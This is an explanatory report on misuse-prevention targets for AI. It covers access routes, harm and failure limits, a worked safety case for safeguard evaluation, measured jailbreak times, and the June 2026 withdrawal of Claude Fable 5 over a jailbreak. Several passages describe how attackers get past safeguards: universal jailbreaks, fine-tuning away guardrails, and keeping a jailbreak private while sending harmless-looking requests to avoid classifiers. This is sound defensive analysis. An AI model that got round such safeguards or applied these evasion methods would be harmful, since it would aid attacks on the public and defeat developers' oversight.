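# Setting prevention targets for AI misuse when access to capabilities cannot be fully controlled

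## What a prevention target is, and which routes to a capability it can cover

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, against the wishes of its developer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses roughly this definition and gives the example of a hacker who attacks critical infrastructure with a model's help. A prevention target is a stated limit on how much misuse, or how much risk of it, a safeguard or policy may let through. A near-zero target treats almost any successful misuse as a failure.

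Whether a near-zero target makes sense depends on how people can get the capability. An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and offer hosted access, where users send requests through an app or a programming interface (API) and get answers. The developer sees this traffic and can screen it with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and outputs they flag as harmful. Under vetted access, the developer admits only users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

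Other developers publish their weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download. Publishing weights is one form of diffusion, the spread of a capability to more holders. The other forms are leaks, copying and independent development.

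### The routes, and who can close them

A route is a way for someone to obtain a capability. The table lists the main ones.

| Route | Who can narrow or close it | Once the capability is out |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for any customer | The developer, with classifiers, account bans or withdrawal of the model; a government, by order | The developer can still close it |
| Vetted access | The developer, through its choice of users and uses | The developer can still close it, user by user |
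| Stolen or resold accounts | The developer, where it detects them; the police | The developer can close accounts one at a time |
| Leaked or stolen weights | The developer, through security before the theft | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Published weights | The publishing developer or its government, before release | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Distillation (training another model on a hosted model's outputs) | The hosted model's developer, in part, by spotting and limiting bulk use | Only the holder of the new model |
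| Independent development by a rival | The rival or its government; other governments can slow it by restricting advanced chips, as far as smuggling allows | Only the rival, and only while it keeps its weights private |

A controlled route is one that a developer or public authority can monitor, restrict or shut down, such as hosted or vetted access. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a developer can patch or withdraw a closed model that turns out to be hazardous, whereas anyone running an open-weight model can turn off the safety tools released with it. Tse and colleagues call open release one-directional because a developer can publish a closed model later but cannot take back a published one.

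Control over the hosted route is also less complete than the table suggests. Users find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Many companies also sell fine-tuning, which is extra training of a hosted model on the customer's own data. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights leaves this second route to an unguarded model, since researchers have used fine-tuning to strip the guardrails from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as from the open-weight Llama-2. The objection is sound, but the fine-tuning route is easier to close, because a company can screen fine-tuning data or stop selling the service. It can do neither for weights that people have already downloaded.

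Rival development is the route to a capability that any single developer can control least, and it tends to widen as training costs fall. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. The paper also cites an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3. Governments could partly enforce nuclear nonproliferation because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical material, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out. Model weights, by contrast, are a file. The nearest thing to uranium is the advanced chip, which does more to limit who can train a frontier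 model than who can run a copy of one.

### Limits on harm, limits on failure, and minimum delays

A prevention target can limit harm, limit the rate at which safeguards fail, or set a minimum time before a capability becomes widely available. People often call all three "preventing misuse", although they cover different routes to a capability.

A harm limit sets how many deaths or how much loss is acceptable in a year. Older industries have such limits. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. For AI, the paper suggests a template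 in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

The usual way to put a single number on harm is to multiply the probability of each outcome by its severity and add up the results. *CENTRY* (2026) defines harm this way, as expected harm over a set period, and adds a "risk budget" that caps how much each component of an AI system may contribute. It is well known that expected harm can be the same for an unlikely catastrophe and a certain but smaller loss. For example, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that an attack kills 100,000 people gives an expected ten deaths a year, the same as ten certain deaths a year. A harm limit for catastrophic misuse therefore probably needs a separate cap on likelihood at each level of severity.

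In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, written at UC Berkeley, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) discuss how to set these limits for AI. They define risk by likelihood and severity, and propose graded severity scales (0 to 10 deaths, 11 to 100, and upwards). But they set no maximum number of deaths and say explicitly that they draw no red lines. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they recommend a threshold for what the model can do: it must not be substantially more useful to a malicious user than the internet, the scientific literature and technical manuals.

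That step from harm back to capability is common. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk. Koessler and colleagues explain that harm limits are more principled, but estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide a release on. They advise companies to set a harm limit first, derive capability thresholds from it, and then rely mainly on those thresholds.

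Because estimates are unreliable, Raman and colleagues also want a margin of safety. The idea comes from engineering, where the safety factor for fasteners on critical structures can be four or more, according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024). Raman and colleagues suggest a threshold about halfway to human-expert level for a model whose developer intends to publish the weights. They would set some thresholds without taking safeguards into account, because in early 2025 they judged virtually all guardrails inadequate or unreliable. When a study gives a range of uncertainty for a model's effect, a developer can compare the top of that range, rather than the average, with the limit.

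They also warn against treating any detectable increase in capability as intolerable, because that would give developers a reason not to look for one. So their advice gives some support to a near-zero limit on successful misuse, but not to a near-zero limit on measured capability.

A failure limit is narrower. It caps the share of harmful requests that a hosted model answers, for example at one in a thousand. Near-zero targets fit best here, because the developer owns the system and can test it by attacking it. A limit per attacker is more informative than a limit per request, because one attacker can try many times. Suppose safeguards stop 99% of harmful requests and each request is an independent try. Someone who tries 100 times then has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Real tries are not independent, because a universal jailbreak can defeat the safeguards for a whole class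 of harmful tasks at once, and an account ban can end the attempts after the third.

The other difficulty is estimating how much harm failures would lead to. Shah and colleagues say that current testing can quantify how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research. One way to attempt it is with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given use.

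Setting a minimum delay means accepting that the capability will spread and trying to gain time before it does. The idea owes much to Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, whose *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues that making the most of "adaptation buffers" is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread. *Helen Toner*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes a buffer as the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability, which society should use to build resilience. Bernardi and colleagues divide that work into making harmful use harder or costlier, reducing the harm when someone tries, and repairing the damage afterwards.

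The developer who reaches a capability first only partly controls how long a buffer lasts. In November 2025, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones and that the gap was shrinking. A developer that publishes its own weights can still build in a short delay. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 first, broader access and the API followed, and the full weights came last.

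A failure limit applies only to hosted and vetted access, because the other routes have no operator who can refuse a request. A minimum delay applies to decisions to publish and efforts to protect weights, though rivals can shorten it. Only a harm limit covers every route, which makes it the right measure for a government. It is awkward for a single company, which would have to answer for models it didn't build.

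### What remains after the safeguards

Ziosi and colleagues distinguish inherent risk, the level before any mitigation, from residual risk, the level afterwards. For misuse, the residual risk that matters is the total over all routes to the capability. A developer can truthfully report a tiny residual risk for its own service while the total stays large. Tse and colleagues note that estimates for open-weight models are especially uncertain because safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release, and training on a small number of harmful examples can undo it.

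Displacement occurs when blocked users move to another route. Because of displacement, a refusal on a hosted service does not count as full prevention.

Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Researchers estimate it by giving one group a model and another group only the internet, then comparing how each does on a proxy for the task. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 15% with it, the uplift is five percentage points.

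Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a baseline without language models, built on historical rates and expert judgement, and then adds their effect. Ziosi and colleagues list other baselines in use: human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. The choice of baseline can determine the result. A model may add a lot of risk compared with a web search but almost none compared with an open-weight model released last month. Raman and colleagues call reasoning from such a recent baseline a slippery slope.

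### A simple model of displacement

The following arithmetic is an illustration with invented numbers. It comes from no study and estimates nothing about the real world.

Take N would-be attackers. A share w of them turns to the hosted model, and the rest go straight to an uncontrolled one. Safeguards on the hosted model block a share b of those who try it. Of the people blocked, a share d moves to the uncontrolled model, which gives a fraction q of the help that the hosted model would have given. Counting each attempt by the help it receives, the number of assisted attempts is

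Nw(1 − b) + Nwbdq + N(1 − w)q

The first term covers people who get past the safeguards, the middle term covers displacement, and the last covers people who never used the hosted model. Let N = 100, w = 0.8 and d = 0.5. The table gives the total for an uncontrolled model that offers 60% of the help and for one that offers none.

| Share blocked (b) | Total if q = 0.6 | Total if q = 0 |
|---|---|---|
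| 0 | 92 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 41.6 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 36.56 | 0.8 |
| 0.999 | 36.06 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 36 | 0 |

Going from no blocking to 99% greatly reduces the total in both columns. Going from 99% to 99.9%, a tenfold cut in safeguard failures, makes a large difference only while the capability is scarce. With no uncontrolled alternative, it cuts the total by 90%, from 0.8 to 0.08. With a fairly good alternative, it cuts the total by about 1.4%, from 36.56 to 36.06, and even perfect safeguards would leave 36 (24 from displaced users and 12 from people who never used the hosted service).

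"Little" here means little as a share of the total. In absolute terms, the tenfold improvement in safeguards prevents 0.72 of an attempt in the scarce case and 0.50 in the other, a small difference. If one attempt could kill thousands of people, preventing half an attempt is worth paying for. But the same money may prevent more attempts if spent elsewhere. At b = 0.99, lowering q from 0.6 to 0.5 prevents about six attempts, roughly twelve times as many as the improvement in safeguards.

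When a capability first appears at the frontier, q is close to zero because no uncontrolled model offers it. As other models catch up, q rises. A near-zero failure limit can therefore keep the total near zero only while the buffer lasts.

The displacement rate d is the least certain number in the model, and nobody appears to have measured it. Deterrence could push it well below one half, because some people will give up after a refusal and others will never start if they expect punishment. Bernardi and colleagues count both denial and the threat of punishment among the ways to reduce harmful use.

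The model also leaves out detection. An attacker on a hosted service leaves a record that the developer can act on or pass to the police, but the developer can't see what someone does with downloaded weights on their own machine. A displaced attempt might therefore be more dangerous than its q suggests. The routes are also less separate than the formula assumes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may be able to study open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, in which case a better uncontrolled model would also lower b.

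Finally, a single value of q has to represent attackers with very different levels of skill. Tse and colleagues separate ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. They think the risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and modifying these models takes so much computing and expertise. But they add that once one capable team has removed the safeguards and published the altered model, ordinary users can download it instead of modifying the model themselves.

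## From a written target to a number: a safety case for a hosted assistant

### A number from xAI, a procedure from the EU

In August, xAI (2025), the company behind the Grok models, made deployment conditional on a model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. The queries came from an internal test set that the company developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. xAI (2025) kept the limit in a revision dated 30 December, but the version that took effect on 30 June 2026 no longer contains it. In that version, xAI (2026) commits to releasing a model only if its risks are acceptable, with a margin of safety, but gives no number for acceptable risk.

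The 1-in-20 rule was a failure limit, though 5% is not near zero. The two 2025 frameworks also contain figures for deaths, but these only identify the requests of most concern within a wider class that gets extra safeguards. They don't limit the harm xAI would accept. The August version focused on requests that could foreseeably lead to more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. The December version used the definition in a Californian law, which starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

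Even as a failure limit, the rule had gaps. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an AI Lab Watch blog post on the August version, complains that the company never specified whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks. A model that refuses 19 in 20 plainly worded questions may answer nearly all of them once someone finds a way past its safeguards. In the copy on the forum LessWrong, the author adds that the company did not report whether it had met the limit. An average can also hide a concentrated failure. In a test of 200 restricted queries, a model could answer all nine that concern one crucial step of an attack and still pass. The limit xAI gave up was therefore weak, but a test could have shown that xAI was breaking it.

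Much of the vocabulary in the June 2026 framework comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code covers the most advanced models. Developers who sign it define measurable "risk tiers" for each serious risk. The tiers must be based on what the model can do, although developers may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The developer then explains why these tiers keep risk acceptable and adds a safety margin for capabilities that improve after testing, tests that miss some of what the model can do, and safeguards that attackers bypass. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until the risk is acceptable.

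The code therefore requires developers to write their own limit on harm, failures or delay, rather than setting one itself. The result will usually be a capability threshold used in place of a harm limit. The risk estimate behind it can be a single word, such as "moderate". According to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, developers choose their own level of acceptable risk but must fix it in advance, so they cannot loosen it just before a release. This protection is only partial, because a developer can still revise its framework if it records how and why.

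Both targets cover the developer's own model but not other routes to the same capability. The European Commission's code does consider those routes in one place: developers need not meet its commitment on securing weights for a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. This is presumably because a thief gains nothing from weights worse than the free ones. A similar argument could apply to refusals on a hosted service, but the code has no matching exemption for safeguards against misuse.

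### From test results to expected harm

A developer with a target still has to connect it to something it can test. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through one way to do this for a hypothetical developer whose assistant could, without safeguards, give real help with a large-scale attack. The team came from Redwood Research, the research programme MATS, MIT and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In their example, the developer must show that the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, measured for example in deaths a year. The institute's summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, presents the link from safeguard tests to risk estimates as the paper's main contribution.

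The case concerns novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. The developer must argue separately that the assistant cannot add serious risk in any other way, such as by helping a trained team. It bases that argument on experts' reading of capability tests.

**Existing risk.** The developer first estimates the risk with no assistant on offer. Experts supply a curve p(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds if someone puts in time t, and a distribution f(t) of how much time novices are willing to put in. They also estimate the number of attempts a year, a, and the average damage from a success, D. The risk is

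R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

In words, the developer takes the chance of success at each length of attempt, weights it by the share of novices who go on that long, and scales the total by the number of attempts and the damage. (In the paper's printed formula for existing risk, the curve for an unguarded assistant stands where the curve for no assistant belongs. This must be a slip, since safeguards would then always produce a negative increase in risk.)

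**Risk with an unguarded assistant.** The calculation is the same, but the curve rises faster because people need less time to reach a given chance of success when the assistant helps them. Experts draw the new curve from tests of dangerous capabilities. They also estimate how many harmful requests a novice would make in a day.

The developer then runs a safeguard evaluation to measure how much time the safeguards add to an attack. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the whole course of an attack, or a less dangerous substitute for it, and keep the requests from the staff who build the safeguards. A red team, playing the attacker, tries to get the model to answer them. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unguarded model would give).

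Clymer and colleagues want the red team to do better than real novices, so that any error overestimates the risk. The developer hires people with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them for success and gives them no shares in the company. They may start with the easiest requests, search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets within a novice's budget. The result for each member is a curve of requests answered against hours spent.

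Bans and fixes need special treatment because attackers on a live service face them repeatedly. Banning testers would waste their time, so the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds hours to their score. A second team sets the number of hours by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Some ways of doing that are illegal to try, so experts have to estimate how long they would take.

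The hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on jailbreaks it has discovered. In that time, a tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the entire set of requests. The developer therefore also runs a fix after every three answered requests, the most that experts think a novice could use in a day. If jailbreaks are found too rarely to show how well the fixes work, the developer gives variants of one jailbreak to several testers and observes how each tester does.

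**Risk with safeguards.** The evaluation gives E(r), the total time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. If a novice makes Q requests a day, the adjusted curve follows from

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Suppose an attack takes 90 requests at three a day, or 30 days of work, and evading the safeguards takes another 45 days. A user of the guarded assistant then needs 75 days to reach the same chance of success that a user of the unguarded one reaches in 30. In this model, safeguards reduce risk because some people give up during the extra 45 days.

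**The difference.** Finally, the developer subtracts the existing risk from the risk with safeguards and compares the result with its limit.

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, although they think a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed, but more people might try if attacks became easier. Another is that attempts are independent, which fails if novices share a jailbreak. At many points in the finished argument, the only evidence is "expert assessment".

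### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

The best public measurements of evasion time come from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which compares two leading systems released six months apart. For each system, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. This took 10 minutes on the earlier system, where the expert used a weakness that was already public. On the later system it took over seven hours, roughly forty times as long, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak.

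By then the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems answered forbidden requests about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. Protection also varied widely. Some recent systems could be jailbroken with simple, widely known methods, and safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology. More capable models were hardly more robust. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained about 10% of the variation in robustness. The effort a company puts into its defences seems to matter more.

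A newer figure concerns cyberattacks. In May 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the institute had needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model already on general release. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks that take the model several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how effective the final version was. The drop from seven hours to six does not show that safeguards got worse, because the models and the kinds of request differ, and for cyber requests six hours may even be an improvement.

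These figures measure how long an expert takes to develop a first jailbreak, but the safety case needs the time a novice would take to complete a whole attack, including delays from bans and fixes. The AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a comparable jailbreak. But a novice may not have to develop one, as the 10-minute case shows. Clymer and colleagues try to address this by having the developer pay for reported jailbreaks and buy any offered for sale at a price a novice could afford.

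### A worked example

A much simplified version of the model can illustrate how much seven hours matters. All the numbers except the seven hours are invented. Novices make 20 attempts a year, and 1 in 20 of those who finish the work succeeds. The work takes 100 weeks without an assistant and 30 weeks with an unguarded one. Every ten weeks, half of the people still working give up. The expected number of successes a year is 20 × 1/20 × 2^(−weeks/10), which equals the share of novices who finish.

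Evasion time depends on how long a jailbreak keeps working. If one jailbreak lasts for the whole attack, evasion adds seven hours. If fixes force the attacker to find a new one every working day, evasion adds 150 times that, or about 26 weeks of 40 hours.

| Situation | Weeks needed | Expected successes a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 100 | 0.001 | none |
| Unguarded assistant | 30 | 0.125 | 0.124 |
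| Safeguards, one lasting jailbreak | 30.2 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| Safeguards, a new jailbreak every working day | 56.3 | 0.020 | 0.019 |

A safeguard that delays an expert by seven hours once reduces the added risk by only about 1%. If the attacker has to start again every day, the same safeguard reduces it by 84%. If each success killed 1,000 people, the assistant would then add about 19 expected deaths a year, so a developer with a limit of ten could not release it.

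The next table starts from that 0.019 and changes one input at a time by a factor of two.

| Change | Added successes a year | Multiple of 0.019 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many attempts | 0.039 | 2.0 |
| A jailbreak takes 3.5 hours, or fixes come half as often | 0.049 | 2.6 |
| Half of novices give up every 20 weeks instead of every 10 | 0.111 | 5.8 |
| The unguarded assistant cuts the work to 15 weeks instead of 30 | 0.141 | 7.3 |
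| The work takes 50 weeks without an assistant instead of 100 | 0 | 0 |

The speed of an attack with the unguarded assistant raises the added risk the most, followed closely by novices' patience. Their effects are similar because the result depends on how long the work takes relative to how long people persist. The red team measures neither, but a developer can check speed by running trials with volunteers on harmless versions of the task. For patience, it has only experts' guesses about people whom nobody can survey. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and advise caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to its details.

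The added risk falls to zero when the attack takes only 50 weeks without the assistant. With the assistant it would take 56 weeks, including the time needed to get past the safeguards, so novices would not use it. But the existing risk has risen from 0.001 to 0.031 successes a year, a 32-fold increase. A good downloadable model could have this effect, if the developer counts such models as part of the existing situation. The safety case for the hosted assistant would then be easier to make even though the public was in more danger. Something like this is likely to happen over time, as training costs fall and other models catch up.

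### Why tests cannot show zero

Testing can put an upper bound on how often a developer's safeguards fail, but no number of tests can show that they never fail. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n. So 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Even the 1-in-20 limit that xAI used to have would take about 60 trials without a single answer.

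Running 30,000 trials takes little effort with automated prompts but a lot with people. If each trial is an expert working for seven hours, 300 trials take 2,100 hours and 30,000 take 210,000 hours, more than a hundred years of full-time work for one person.

The test prompts' lack of independence is a bigger problem than their cost. If 30,000 prompts are variations on a hundred methods of attack, a developer may learn little more from them than from a hundred trials, and the bound is nearer 3% than 1 in 10,000. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, concentrate on whatever nearly worked and can share what they find. A model could refuse 30,000 test prompts in a row and still be jailbroken by every expert who spends a day on it. This probably describes some well-defended models in 2025, given that the AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

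Against a determined attacker, safeguards are better measured by the hours needed to evade them than by how often they fail, and on that measure a near-zero target may be achievable. In the worked example, the added risk would reach zero if evasion took 18.7 hours for each working day of help, a little under three times the seven hours assumed. Beyond that point the assistant would save a novice no time, even though its safeguards would still fail whenever someone worked at them for long enough. The estimate is still uncertain, and it depends on every guess about how long the work takes without the assistant.

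### Limiting the harm after a failure

Developers can also reply that someone who jailbreaks the assistant still has work to do before carrying out an attack, and that in the meantime the developer may notice, ban the account and fix the weakness. Clymer and colleagues include this in their safety case, where the developer keeps the red team working after release and promises to bring the risk back down within one month of a warning.

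They test the promise with a simulation in which novices start attempts at random times and the safeguards stop working completely on a chosen date. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit because attempts already under way need time to finish, so the promised one month is fast enough. They describe the one-month figure as arbitrary, and the simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak does not attract new attackers, which seems optimistic.

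The result depends heavily on how long the attack takes. In the worked example, a month without safeguards saves an attacker less than four weeks out of 56. Even if every attacker got the full benefit, the added risk would rise by only about 31%. But if the work took three weeks with an unguarded assistant, an attacker could finish it within the month. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their developer probably could not respond to quick attacks in time, and they leave these as an open problem. The argument suits biological attacks fairly well because they require long laboratory work. It doesn't suit many cyberattacks, so a universal jailbreak for cyber requests is harder to dismiss.

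Fast fixes also require the developer to know about the jailbreak. The hypothetical developer learns of one when a classifier flags its outputs, when someone posts it online or when someone claims the reward. An attacker can avoid all three by keeping the jailbreak private and sending requests that look harmless to the classifiers. This corresponds to the lasting jailbreak in the worked example, where the assistant adds 0.123 successes a year instead of 0.019. Most of the safeguards' benefit therefore depends on detection, and the time experts need to find a first jailbreak has little to do with that. A developer that wants credit for fast fixes should have to show how often it catches jailbreaks that nobody has reported to it.

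Bans have a similar weakness. They delay an attacker only to the extent that identity checks make a new account hard to get, and a stolen account is already tied to someone else's identity. A test that excludes illegal methods will tend to overstate the difficulty for attackers, unless the experts' correction is large enough.

When fixes fail, the developer in the safety case can restrict access to the assistant. This step temporarily ended general use of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It stops further help immediately, but attackers keep the answers they already have, so one who has most of what they need loses little.

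## A hosted model withdrawn over a jailbreak: Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later it shut the model down for every customer because the US government had learned of a jailbreak and restricted who could use the model. By most outside accounts the jailbreak was minor, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an extra filter. The dispute was about how small a safeguard failure can justify withdrawing a model.

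### Eighteen days of export controls

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months before Fable 5's release, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model and let only a handful of organisations use it. Fable 5's additional safeguards were therefore the only difference between the public model and one that Anthropic trusted very few people to use.

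On 2 June, a week before the release, President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI. It created a voluntary process for developers and the government to work together on frontier releases and provided for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The Decoder reported that officials later complained that Anthropic had not waited for the clearinghouse to be set up. The White House launched one only in July, according to the blog of Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. Anthropic's side has given two versions of what the government knew in advance. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says that officials had several notices of the release and did not object. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic makes the stronger claim that it had explicit approval.

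On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. At 5:21 pm on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a person close to the company cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

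The letter required a government licence before Anthropic gave any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg, which saw a copy, reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (The Straits Times) that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (iTnews) that Lutnick warned the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The reports are compatible because Lutnick named the danger his legal powers require him to name but gave no technical reason for thinking it had increased that week.

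The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. A developer can see an account's payment details and roughly where its traffic comes from, but neither proves citizenship. Limiting hosted access to a particular group at short notice is therefore much harder than shutting it off for everyone, which is easy.

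It is also unclear whether the government had the power to issue the order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's briefing, calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by lawyers at Mayer Brown, explains why the order is open to challenge. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, provided no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that authority in June. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Until a court or Congress settles the question, a government's power to cut off access to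 a hosted model through export controls is less certain than it looked on 12 June.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Lutnick publicly explained that the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. He did not describe the test the model had passed. Anthropic has since released newer versions for general use, including *Claude Fable 5.2*.

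### How the safeguards sort requests

Fable 5 has several layers of protection. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests, runs classifiers during each conversation, and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. It also now keeps customers' data for 30 days. Some customers disliked this change, but it lets Anthropic's staff investigate jailbreaks.

Requests are harder to classify in cybersecurity than in most fields because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. In a post published after the model's return, Anthropic divides cyber requests into four categories.

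| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to users it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
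| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is a false alarm |

Blocking requests that are probably harmless creates what Anthropic calls a safety margin. A classifier cannot tell exactly where harmful requests begin, so Anthropic sets the boundary for blocking well within the range of harmless requests. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only answers that Anthropic thinks are unlikely to do harm.

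A wide margin can block many harmless requests, because they vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose users send a million requests about security, and 100 are harmful. These numbers, like the rates in the table, are invented.

| Safety margin | Share of harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (blocks 1% of harmless requests) | 95% | 5 | 10,000 |
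| Wide (blocks 5%) | 99% | 1 | 50,000 |
| Very wide (blocks 20%) | 99.9% | 0.1 | 200,000 |

Moving from the narrow margin to the wide one stops four more harmful requests but adds 40,000 false alarms, or 10,000 for each extra harmful request stopped. The next step adds about 167,000 for each. A near-zero failure limit may still be justified if a single answer could help to black out a city. But many of the blocked users would be defenders trying to fix their own systems, so blocking them would also reduce security.

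Anthropic has not published the real rates. It says that a new classifier, trained after the Amazon report, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also admits that the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the first version too restrictive. Anthropic does not state how many attempts the 99% figure is based on, and by the 3/n rule even a test with no failures would need about 300 to support it. More importantly, the figure applies to one known technique, and an attacker who hears that it no longer works will try something else.

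Anthropic also tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. Fable 5 had identified several vulnerabilities and written code to demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the demonstration could reproduce it, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

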